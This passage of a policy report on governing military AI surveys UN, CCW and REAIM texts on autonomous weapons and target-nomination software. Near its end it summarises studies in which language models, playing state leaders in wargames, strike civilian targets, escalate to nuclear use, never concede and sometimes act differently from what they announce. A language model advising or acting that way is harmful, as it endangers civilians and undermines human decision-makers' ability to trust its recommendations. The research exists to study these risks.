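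A similar rule for decision-support would let software nominate radars as targets but leave it to people to search for civilian buses and warehouses being used for military purposes. The rule would not have protected the school in Minab, because the database listed it as a military facility.

Limits on duration might have helped there. A circling munition should stop searching after a set time because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date, and a target file goes out of date in the same way. States could agree that a target nomination lapses after a fixed period unless someone adds new evidence. Without the evidence requirement, an officer could renew a thousand old entries with one command.

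An area limit could confine a nomination tool to places where testers have measured its errors. The rule that only a human may change the targets would also be useful for software like Lavender, because a named commander would have to set the score that puts a person on the list, and the software could not lower that score to produce more names. A limit on the number of engagements would become a limit on approvals per hour, which would limit tempo.

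Other ideas depend on the software being part of a weapon. Deactivating a munition in flight can save the people below it, but switching off a nomination tool does not remove the names it has already put on a list or change the mind of an officer who has read them. The capability test would also work badly, because almost any database, including one an army uses to plan food deliveries, can produce a ranked list of places.

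The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could apply only in part to decision-support software. The ICRC argues that in realistic combat these autonomous weapons would pose a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A person carrying out an attack may notice a white flag, but is unlikely to when bombing a house from an aircraft at night. The stronger objection to software that nominates people as targets is that it often relies on indirect evidence, such as phone records, and addressing this requires a rule about evidence.

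### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group sent its report to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to begin formal negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate. The ICRC wanted states to negotiate in 2027.

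The governments had set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September, for which there is another machine-made United Nations transcript.

**Russia** saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but said each state should decide what form that control takes. It wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

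**The United States** praised the new description and the paragraphs on human judgement. It asked for several more years of talks, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons.

**China** supported developing rules within the Convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. It did not say whether those rules should be binding. **Israel** stressed that the agreed elements leave open what form an instrument would take and said it was ready to continue the discussion.

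Treaty supporters such as Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Brazil saw no point in more years of discussion. Norway wanted negotiations to aim for a binding text but leave room for practical guidelines. The ICRC argued that the Group had finished its work, and thought states could settle the missing prohibitions during negotiations.

Singapore objected that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most significant capabilities stayed out. The objection is serious, because Russia and the United States are among the states a treaty would most need to restrain. But waiting for them to agree lets them set the pace, and they have less reason than others to hurry.

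The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits by drawing out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the Group may also recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The agreement fell short of UN Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

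The new mandate is stronger than the old one in that it requires the Group to develop an instrument, rather than only formulate elements of one. However, the Group is not obliged to reach agreement by 2028, and the states that oppose binding rules keep their veto.

Article 8 of the Convention may offer a way around part of that veto, because it lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations would be enough. Panama suggested exploring this option at the preparatory meeting, and a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had already listed it. But such a conference must adopt protocols in the same manner as the Convention itself, which was adopted by consensus in 1980, so the majority could probably start negotiations this way without being able to finish them.

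### The vote in the General Assembly

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The previous year's resolution had the support of 156 states.

These figures are much higher than the number of states that demanded immediate negotiations in Geneva, partly because the resolutions are easier to support. The 2025 text urged the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". A government could vote for that without committing itself to a treaty or a date. Still, the vote shows that the opponents of new rules are a small minority, and it would help any states that later want to negotiate in the Assembly, where no state has a veto.

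The resolutions, like the Geneva text, are about weapons. The 2025 draft before the UN General Assembly reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, "including autonomous weapons systems". A program that ranks targets on a screen is not obviously a weapon, so we cannot read the 163 votes as support for limits on decision-support.

### Whether to widen the talks

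The best argument for bringing decision-support into the talks is that it poses the same danger to the people under attack as autonomous weapons do. If software mistakes a baker's van for a launcher, the baker is in danger whether a munition acts on the mistake or an officer approves the strike after a 20-second review. Software that nominates targets is also already in use on a large scale. If the rules cover only systems that attack without human approval, forces have an incentive to keep the approval step but cut back the review it is supposed to involve.

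SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with broader discussions of military AI. Some participants want to go further, including Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, which told the preparatory meeting in September that states should prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and also regulate other military uses of AI. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event about "Military AI Beyond Weapons" alongside the Group's own meetings on 1 September.

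The Convention itself is an obstacle to discussing decision-support, since it covers conventional weapons. In September Russia objected to discussing explosive weapons in populated areas because it doubted that the topic fell within the Convention's mandate, and it said that new topics should come up only if everyone already agreed on them. Its objection would be stronger against decision-support software, which doesn't fire anything.

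Time is another difficulty. The Group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years and still lost much of its text in the last two days. Describing an autonomous weapon took more than a decade, and a definition of decision-support would have to separate target-nomination software from maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. States that dislike the present text could use the new topic to reopen it. India would probably resist a broad definition because it wants to avoid stigmatising new technology. It also opposes parallel sets of rules in other forums.

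On balance, adding all decision-support to the two-year mandate would be a mistake. Delegates would probably spend the time arguing about scope and end up with rules for neither autonomous weapons nor decision-support. Within the present mandate, they could settle the narrower question of when a chain of software, approval and weapon counts as autonomous. The text could state that a list compiled by software does not become a "specific group of targets" just because someone approves it with a single click, and that a system that treats silence as consent is always covered.

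Both points concern weapons, so Russia could not easily dismiss them as outside the Convention. They would also make it harder to escape the rules with a token approval. Software that passes its recommendations to a human crew would remain outside, so states that want limits on it will have to seek them in another forum.

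## United Nations and REAIM commitments on military AI

Two General Assembly resolutions, three summit documents and a declaration that the United States drafted in 2023 deal with military AI in general, so they cover software that only advises commanders, such as a program that nominates targets, as well as drones that attack them. All are voluntary, and none limits how fast a headquarters may approve targets. The United States once wrote and endorsed such texts but now votes against them or declines to join them.

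### The summit texts

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits because the talks on autonomous weapons covered too little of what militaries do with AI. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the Dutch also wanted companies and researchers to take part alongside diplomats. The summits were open to every state except Russia, which the organisers excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine.

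The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action that about 60 governments endorsed, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not endorse it. The endorsing governments recognised that AI can shape decisions, and pledged to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using it. This covers a commander who accepts a plan from software. On speed, the Call deals only with how quickly armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly officers may work with a system once they have it. Adopting AI late may put armed forces at a disadvantage, and adopting it before enough testing may cause harm.

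The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went further. Its Blueprint for Action lists decision-support in combat operations, alongside AI-enabled weapons, among the uses of AI that need particular attention from policymakers. It also calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. About 60 governments endorsed it, again including the United States, but China did not. The word "appropriate" is the weak point, because the Blueprint offers no test for whether an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is involved enough.

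Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the roughly 80 governments present signed the recommendations, which call on states to assess the risks of military AI in more detail (Ermert, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, drawing on Reuters, adds that the principles cover human accountability for AI-driven weapons, clear chains of command and, where possible, openness about oversight. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine signed, while the United States and China declined.

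The United States refused to sign, and roughly two dozen other governments that had endorsed the Seoul text did not sign this one either. Gamereactor attributes the hesitation partly to strained relations between the United States and its European allies. Officials also worried that a state that restrains itself may fall behind rivals that do not. This worry is odd because the document has no legal force and sets no numerical limits. Governments may expect even vague promises to constrain them, or they may not have wanted to sign without the United States.

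At the first REAIM summit, the Dutch government announced an expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The report's main argument is that responsibility has to be part of a system from its design through purchase, testing and use, rather than beginning with the person who reads the output. For decision-support, this is more useful than most of what governments have signed, because it directs attention to whoever set the score that puts a person on a target list and whoever decided that ten officers could review 3,000 targets a day. But the commissioners do not represent governments, which have no obligation to respond to them.

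### The American declaration

At the Hague summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it issued a revised version in November 2023. More than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. American officials said at the time that military AI included decision-support systems for leaders at every level, as well as weapons.

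Its measures are more practical than those of the REAIM texts. Endorsing states should keep the use of AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and test systems for the uses the military has defined, throughout their working lives. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

One measure directly addresses the main danger of decision-support. States should train both the people who use military AI and those who approve its use to understand what a system can and cannot do, so that they can judge its output in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The measure doesn't specify what the training should achieve, so a one-hour slide presentation and a course in which officers must catch planted errors would both satisfy it.

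Under the Biden administration, the endorsing states met to discuss how to put the declaration into practice. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the United States had since suspended its efforts, even though the declaration had gained considerable support among like-minded states. The other states can still follow the text and could meet without the United States, but the process has lost the government that organised it and has the most experience of using such software in war.

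### Two resolutions and a report

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought a resolution on military AI to the UN in 2024. Rijksoverheid's *Verenigde Naties (VN) nemen Nederlandse AI-resolutie aan* (2024), the Dutch government's announcement, presents the resolution as a result of the 2023 Call to Action. The resolution was meant to get all countries to discuss military AI more often and more concretely, and so lay a basis for later norms. Faster decision-making is among the first military uses the announcement mentions.

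The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain. According to the Korean Mission to the UN's *First resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), it also recognises the need to harness the benefits of AI while minimising its risks. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2024. Worthy News' *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army* (2024) reports that 165 states, including the United States and China, voted in favour, Russia and North Korea voted against, and six states abstained. The General Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239.

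It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting report, published in June 2025, consists mostly of submissions from states, followed by those from other bodies, including the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the ICRC and the Global Commission. The Secretary-General added his own observations and conclusions and recommended that states set up a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states. The report is a useful record of positions, but it does not commit the governments that contributed to it.

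The sponsors introduced a second resolution in autumn 2025, with 63 co-sponsors. They described a step-by-step approach with no fixed endpoint, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the introduction. This time the United States voted against, Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

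Support therefore hardly changed in a year, but the United States and Israel, which had not opposed the first resolution, opposed the second. The United States runs Maven and Israel runs Lavender, the two best-documented targeting systems. Iran abstained on the second resolution three months before the United States and Israel attacked it.

Resolution 80/58 mainly sets up a discussion, so states that voted against it were opposing talks at which delegates could not adopt anything. States would hold three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026 on the Secretary-General's observations, "existing and emerging normative proposals" and next steps. UNODA would support the meeting and give the First Committee a "written factual summary".

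### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN meeting of their kind. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts briefed delegates on Maven's role in the war against Iran and on systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Decision-support was therefore a main subject, which it has never been in the autonomous weapons talks.

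Many governments and civil society groups warned that faster combat decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and make unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths more likely. They also feared that a faster pace would weaken compliance with humanitarian law.

Participants considered remedies of very different strength:

- a binding ban on AI in targeting systems
- a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people
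- non-binding measures such as exchanges of information

The first would be drastic because, depending on its wording, it could prohibit models that detect a clinic next to a target as well as those that nominate people for attack. The second could change nothing, because an army whose officers sign off on every strike can claim that AI already makes no such decisions. Exchanging information is the easiest to agree on and would at least address the shortage of facts about how reviewers work, if governments were willing to share any. Delegates reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, but most participants thought further consultations would be useful.

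Much of the meeting was about where to hold those consultations. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and that many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join and which reports to the General Assembly. Several wanted to limit such a group to particular topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, since military AI as a whole is too large a subject. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, suggested that governments use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do in the autumn.

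The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security the same week. The centre can sustain research and contacts between meetings, but it cannot negotiate on behalf of states.

### The First Committee in autumn 2026

On 20 October 2026, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching an initiative on military AI. The initiative's mandate and voting rules are unconfirmed, as is whether it is the working group that many states wanted. The report appeared before the committee's vote on autonomous weapons on 29 October, so it may describe a proposal rather than a decision. It is safer not to assume that a working group exists until a resolution with a mandate and a vote is on record.

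The division between states in that month's debate is clearer. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and warned that, without human control, AI could worsen existing problems. The United States replied that the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence in the military domain". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

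Two other votes that autumn could be mistaken for decisions on military AI. The resolution that 163 states supported on 29 October concerns autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports five votes against it and nine abstentions, including China's. In November the Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. That text expressly excludes military uses, as the Russian technology site CNews notes.

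### The texts compared

| Text | States in favour | Binding? | Covers decision-support? | Limits tempo? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | About 60 | No | Yes, through its wording on decisions | No | Further summits |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | No | Yes | No | Meetings of endorsing states, now without US leadership |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | About 60 | No | Yes, by name | No | Further summits |
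| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | 165 in committee | No | Yes, as part of military AI | No | Secretary-General's report |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 | No | Yes, as part of military AI | No | Three days of exchanges and a factual summary |
| REAIM recommendations, 2026 | 35 | No | Yes, as part of military AI | No | Summit in Nairobi, April 2027 |

The most widely supported texts call for the least action by armed forces. A government that votes for a UN resolution agrees that international law applies to military AI and that talks should continue. The Political Declaration contains the most detailed measures, but fewer than a third of UN members endorsed it.

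No part of the follow-up requires a government to report what its own forces do, so endorsing states will usually not find out whether another endorser has trained all its reviewers or none.

### A fast headquarters under these texts

In the hypothetical command, ten officers review 3,000 targets a day and have 2.4 minutes for each. Suppose its government has endorsed every document in the table.

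The command satisfies the commitments to human responsibility and a clear chain of command, because a named officer approves each target and can answer for it afterwards. If the army has tested the software and sent the officers on a course about automation bias, it has probably done what the Political Declaration asks as well. The only requirement it might fail is "appropriate human involvement", and the government itself decides what is appropriate.

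If the commander doubles the list to 6,000 targets, that leaves 72 seconds to review each one. The officers are still responsible, the chain of command is the same, and the training certificates remain valid. The commitments don't require the commander to stop, or even to record that the review time has halved.

These texts mainly ensure that somebody is responsible after an attack, and do much less to ensure that this person could have decided differently beforehand. Expecting an inquiry can make an officer take more care, but care takes time, and the officer does not control the length of the list. The Global Commission's approach suits this problem better because it includes the people who decide on staffing and workload, although a government would still have to turn it into a rule.

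### Who wants which forum

The sponsors want an inclusive, gradual process, but in 2026 they faced a timing problem. As Just Security explains, the First Committee meets in October, but the parties to the CCW would not decide until November whether to continue the autonomous weapons talks. A new working group might have duplicated those talks, and waiting would have delayed the process by a year. Small delegations were also tired after a series of UN working groups on cyber, outer space and biological weapons. The parties have since extended the autonomous weapons talks by two years, which partly resolves the problem. The sponsors can now leave autonomous weapons to that forum and design a mandate around everything else, especially decision-support.

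The United States objects to the UN dealing with AI at all. When it voted against resolution 80/58, it argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would grossly violate national sovereignty. It then stayed away from the June exchanges. In the Security Council in September 2026, its representative rejected global governance of AI and transferring responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews.

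The United States also argued to the First Committee, in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), that secure and robust AI will reduce unintentional harm in war by improving commanders' situational awareness. That is possible, and it is the best reason not to treat all decision-support as a threat to civilians. The American government could support this claim with evidence, and the unpublished Minab investigation would be an obvious place to start.

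Russia says it does not oppose a dialogue on military AI, provided it is inclusive, engages all the major powers and works by consensus. It called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. It proposes holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and agree on recommendations. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) praises the Commission's advisory role, settled procedures and rule of consensus. Russia repeated the proposal in June 2026, when it had little chance of success. Earlier that year, the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the Commission's agenda, and the Commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods.

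Russia resists binding rules on military AI, but it does not oppose treaties in general. In the same First Committee debate in October, it promoted a binding treaty on cybersecurity built around national sovereignty.

China voted for both resolutions, attended the exchanges and supports a new UN process. At the June meeting, it accused the United States, which was absent, of supervising its AI companies too weakly. In the Security Council, it called for restrictions and close cooperation. But it endorsed neither the 2024 nor the 2026 REAIM text. Just Security expects China to be cautious about anything that would quickly constrain its military advantages.

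The remaining dispute is over whether a working group should adopt recommendations by majority, as the General Assembly does, or by consensus. Just Security suggests that a promise of consensus could make the United States and Russia more open to a new process, because each could block anything it found unacceptable.

This seems right for Russia but doubtful for the United States. The Disarmament Commission works by consensus, but the United States still refused to have emerging technologies on its agenda. The United States also did not attend the June exchanges, which could not adopt anything. It does take part in the CCW talks, which run by consensus, and in October it proposed a five-year process there towards a non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A veto may therefore be necessary to bring the United States in, but it has not been enough at the UN, so at present a consensus rule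 would give Russia a veto without securing American participation.

The UN's new permanent mechanism on cybersecurity suggests what such a veto can lead to. States agreed in 2025 to create it, and by October 2026 Ukraine was accusing Russia of trying to control the mechanism from outside because Russia could not control it from within. Russia called such accusations unfounded.

Outvoted states can disregard a recommendation adopted by majority vote, but they could also disregard one adopted by consensus, because neither would be legally binding. A treaty could fail without the main military powers. For recommendations on how to train reviewers or record what software proposed, a detailed text that 150 governments accept is probably more useful than a vague one that Russia has approved. The sponsors should therefore not agree at the start to decide every question by consensus. They could reserve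 consensus for measures that work only if rivals take part, such as exchanging information with each other.

### Whether voluntary principles change practice

Supporters of the voluntary texts can point to diplomatic progress since 2023. A summit statement that year led to a UN resolution, which led to a report and then to a meeting where governments discussed the pace of targeting. The autonomous weapons talks had not produced such a discussion in more than a decade. Bruun and colleagues also find that international work on AI and security grew in breadth and depth in 2025. However, this diplomatic progress is little evidence of what happens in a targeting cell.

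The principles could plausibly influence military practice in two ways. The first is through the law. A court asks what a reasonable commander would have done, and a commander whose government has publicly accepted the need to train people against automation bias can hardly argue that the danger was unknown. No court has yet used the texts in this way.

The second is through purchasing. NATO allies also use the Maven Smart System, and several large European states signed the 2026 recommendations. If those governments made it a condition of purchase that every recommendation from the system show the age of its evidence, the supplier might well build the feature for all its customers, including the United States. REAIM would be a reasonable place to arrange this because it brings companies and governments together. There is no public sign that any government has tried it.

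The evidence against the voluntary approach is more concrete, and most of it comes from the United States. The US government wrote the declaration that warns of automation bias, yet less than three years after the revised text, officials listed over-reliance on Maven as one of the failures behind the Minab strike. Outsiders do not know whether the staff had received the training that the declaration describes, and the other endorsing states had no procedure for asking.

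Mexico urged governments to avoid a narrative about the benefits of military AI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, arguing that talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation rather than the prevention of conflict. Resolution 79/239 is open to this criticism because it recognises benefits alongside risks. But a text that recognised no benefits would have lost many of the resolution's 165 votes, and it would have been wrong about the cases in which software finds civilians whom a hurried officer would have missed.

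The texts hardly bind the four states that matter most here. Russia has never endorsed any of them, and Israel voted against resolution 80/58. China has accepted no set of principles since 2023, and the United States has abandoned its own. The texts do more to bind other states with substantial armed forces, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, which uses decision-support in a war every day.

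The principles are too loose to show whether the 35 signatories are following them. The signatories could fix this without American or Russian consent by agreeing, at the Nairobi summit in April 2027, to publish how they train reviewers and how many planted errors those reviewers catch in tests. A signatory that refused would at least have to explain why.

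## Escalation between states and the pledges to keep major decisions in human hands

When two rival states both use fast decision-support software, a wrong recommendation can lead one to strike the other and start a war. The attacked state cannot know that the strike resulted from a software error, such as a misread image, and its own software will soon be advising its commanders on how to respond. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of the most serious decisions, especially the use of nuclear weapons. These promises mostly concern who gives the order rather than the software that shapes what that person knows.

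### From an incident to a war

Suppose the navies of two hostile states patrol the same strait. The first state's software labels a survey ship as a minelayer, an officer approves a warning shot, and the shell hits the ship. The second state's software rates the shot as the probable start of an attack and recommends moving missile launchers out of their bases because they are easy to hit there. The first state's satellites detect the launchers moving, which would also happen before an attack, and its software recommends destroying them on the road.

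A person approves every step, and each step is a defensible answer to the one before. But only the first state knows that the shot was a mistake. An ambassador can explain the mistake before the launchers move if the steps are a day apart, but probably not if they are ten minutes apart.

When two warning systems share a flaw, both can give the same false alarm, and an officer might take the second as confirmation of the first. Suppose each system gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If they err independently, both will do so on the same day about once in 27 years. If both depend on the same model or satellite feed, it could happen more than three times a year. An enemy could also cause the error. Klare reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems and lead to a hasty launch.

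Speed also adds to the pressure to act first. A commander who expects to lose launchers within minutes has a reason to fire them now, and an enemy who understands this has a reason to strike even sooner. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns that AI may create incentives for pre-emptive strikes, and that misperception is more likely when decisions are made faster and with less human oversight.

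Diplomacy suffers most, because people cannot negotiate much faster than they used to. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 recorded hours in meetings, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Leaders who have only minutes must rely on options that people or software prepared earlier.

These arguments rest mostly on reasoning, with little direct evidence. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war. AI could also prevent a war. The Observer Research Foundation notes that more accurate processing could reduce false alarms in early-warning systems.

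### How much time is left to decide

A simple relation shows how AI can both add time and remove it:

**time to decide = warning time − assessment − communication − execution**

Warning time runs from the first sign of an attack to the moment a response would be too late. Assessment is the time staff and software need to work out what is happening. Communication is the time needed to reach the leader and pass on the order, and execution is the time forces need to carry it out.

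In a hypothetical case, a state has 12 minutes' warning of an attack and needs 1 minute for communication and 2 to carry out the leader's decision. If assessment takes 5 minutes, the leader has 4 minutes to decide. If AI cuts assessment to 1 minute, the leader has 8. But if the rival also uses AI to prepare its attack with less visible activity, and warning falls to 7 minutes, the leader has only 3 minutes, less than before either side had AI.

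| Who uses AI | Warning | Assessment | Communication and execution | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 12 min | 5 min | 3 min | 4 min |
| Only the defender, for assessment | 12 min | 1 min | 3 min | 8 min |
| Both, the rival for a faster attack | 7 min | 1 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Only the rival, for a faster attack | 7 min | 5 min | 3 min | −1 min |

The last row shows why a state may feel forced to adopt the technology. Without it, the response would come a minute late even if the leader decided instantly. Yet when both sides adopt it, each leader can have less time to decide than if neither had.

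If both states used AI only for assessment, each leader would have eight minutes. But software that recognises a launcher can help a state either notice an attack or plan one, and its rival cannot easily tell which.

AI can reduce warning time only so far, because it does not make ballistic missiles fly faster. It can even lengthen the warning by detecting preparations that analysts would have missed. The larger doubt is whether the time it saves leads to better decisions. If the assessment takes one minute because nobody compares the alarm with a second sensor, the leader has eight minutes to consider an assessment that may be wrong. Spending two of those minutes on an independent check would still leave six.

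A state can also escape much of this pressure if its forces can survive a first strike. Its leader can then wait to see whether the missiles land, because the state could still respond afterwards.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two 2024 studies, both summarised in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), examined how language models act when they lead a state in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames among invented nations, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a US-China wargame could be more aggressive than human national security experts.

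Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how often models choose targets that the law protects. He ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, divided equally among military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

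| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per run | Runs with at least one | Strikes on dual-use targets per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.8 |

Strikes on civilian targets were rare even for Llama, given that a run could include up to 252 actions. But the list clearly named the targets, so a model that chose to bomb a refugee camp had not misidentified it. Strikes on dual-use targets are harder to judge because some could be lawful. The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between Llama and Gemini.

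Drinkall also assigned each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that looks restrained at the start of a crisis may therefore give harsher advice later. Drinkall cautions that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison.

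Payne studied nuclear escalation directly and tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions formed a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

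Payne measured how far the players escalated, how well their actions matched their announcements and how accurately they predicted each other. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear weapons or higher. Some of the higher levels are threats, so the share of games with actual nuclear strikes may be lower. Opponents de-escalated after a nuclear move only 25 per cent of the time.

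No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight that had a final turn. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The deadlines limited the number of turns but left the models as much time to think about each one, so the result is more about running out of chances to act than about deciding in haste. Payne adds that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

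The games also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more severe one, a change visible only to that player. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Two accidents turned severe choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, in one case after the model had described its planned strikes as limited to military targets. Gemini chose all-out war once without an accident.

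The models could misread each other even without an accident. In one game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

### What the simulations can show about real advice

The rates depend heavily on the design of the test. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied which country was making the decision, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

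This looks very different from Payne's 95 per cent of games, but the tasks also differed. Payne's models played to win over many turns against an opponent who might deceive them, while the benchmark's models answered a single multiple-choice question. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real commander.

The instability of the answers matters more for decision-support. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A commander who asked only once would not see this variation. Asking five times would take little extra time and could expose an unstable recommendation, though consistent answers could still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose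 nuclear use most often.

The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a board-game scenario where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none of the runs in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to write out its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. When told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent of runs. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

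An army can use such tests to learn what to look for in its own system. If a model never proposes a concession, a commander choosing among its plans will not see that option, however careful the review. If the model's advice becomes harsher near a deadline, the staff should know that before they enter a deadline into the system.

The simulations cannot show how officials would respond to a model's advice, because the models either acted as leaders themselves or recommended actions that no official then accepted or rejected. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to study people and models working together, and to test systems with the documents, tools and instructions that an organisation uses. A useful experiment would give the same crisis to officers with and without a model's advice and compare how far they escalate. Until someone runs it, the simulations justify caution and testing, but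 they should not be treated as a forecast of war.

### The pledges on nuclear weapons

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House published this wording and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

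The Lima statement has two strengths. Both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting, and what counts as using a nuclear weapon is fairly clear. But it covers only the final decision. If software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders retaliation three minutes later, the decision still meets the statement's standard of human control.

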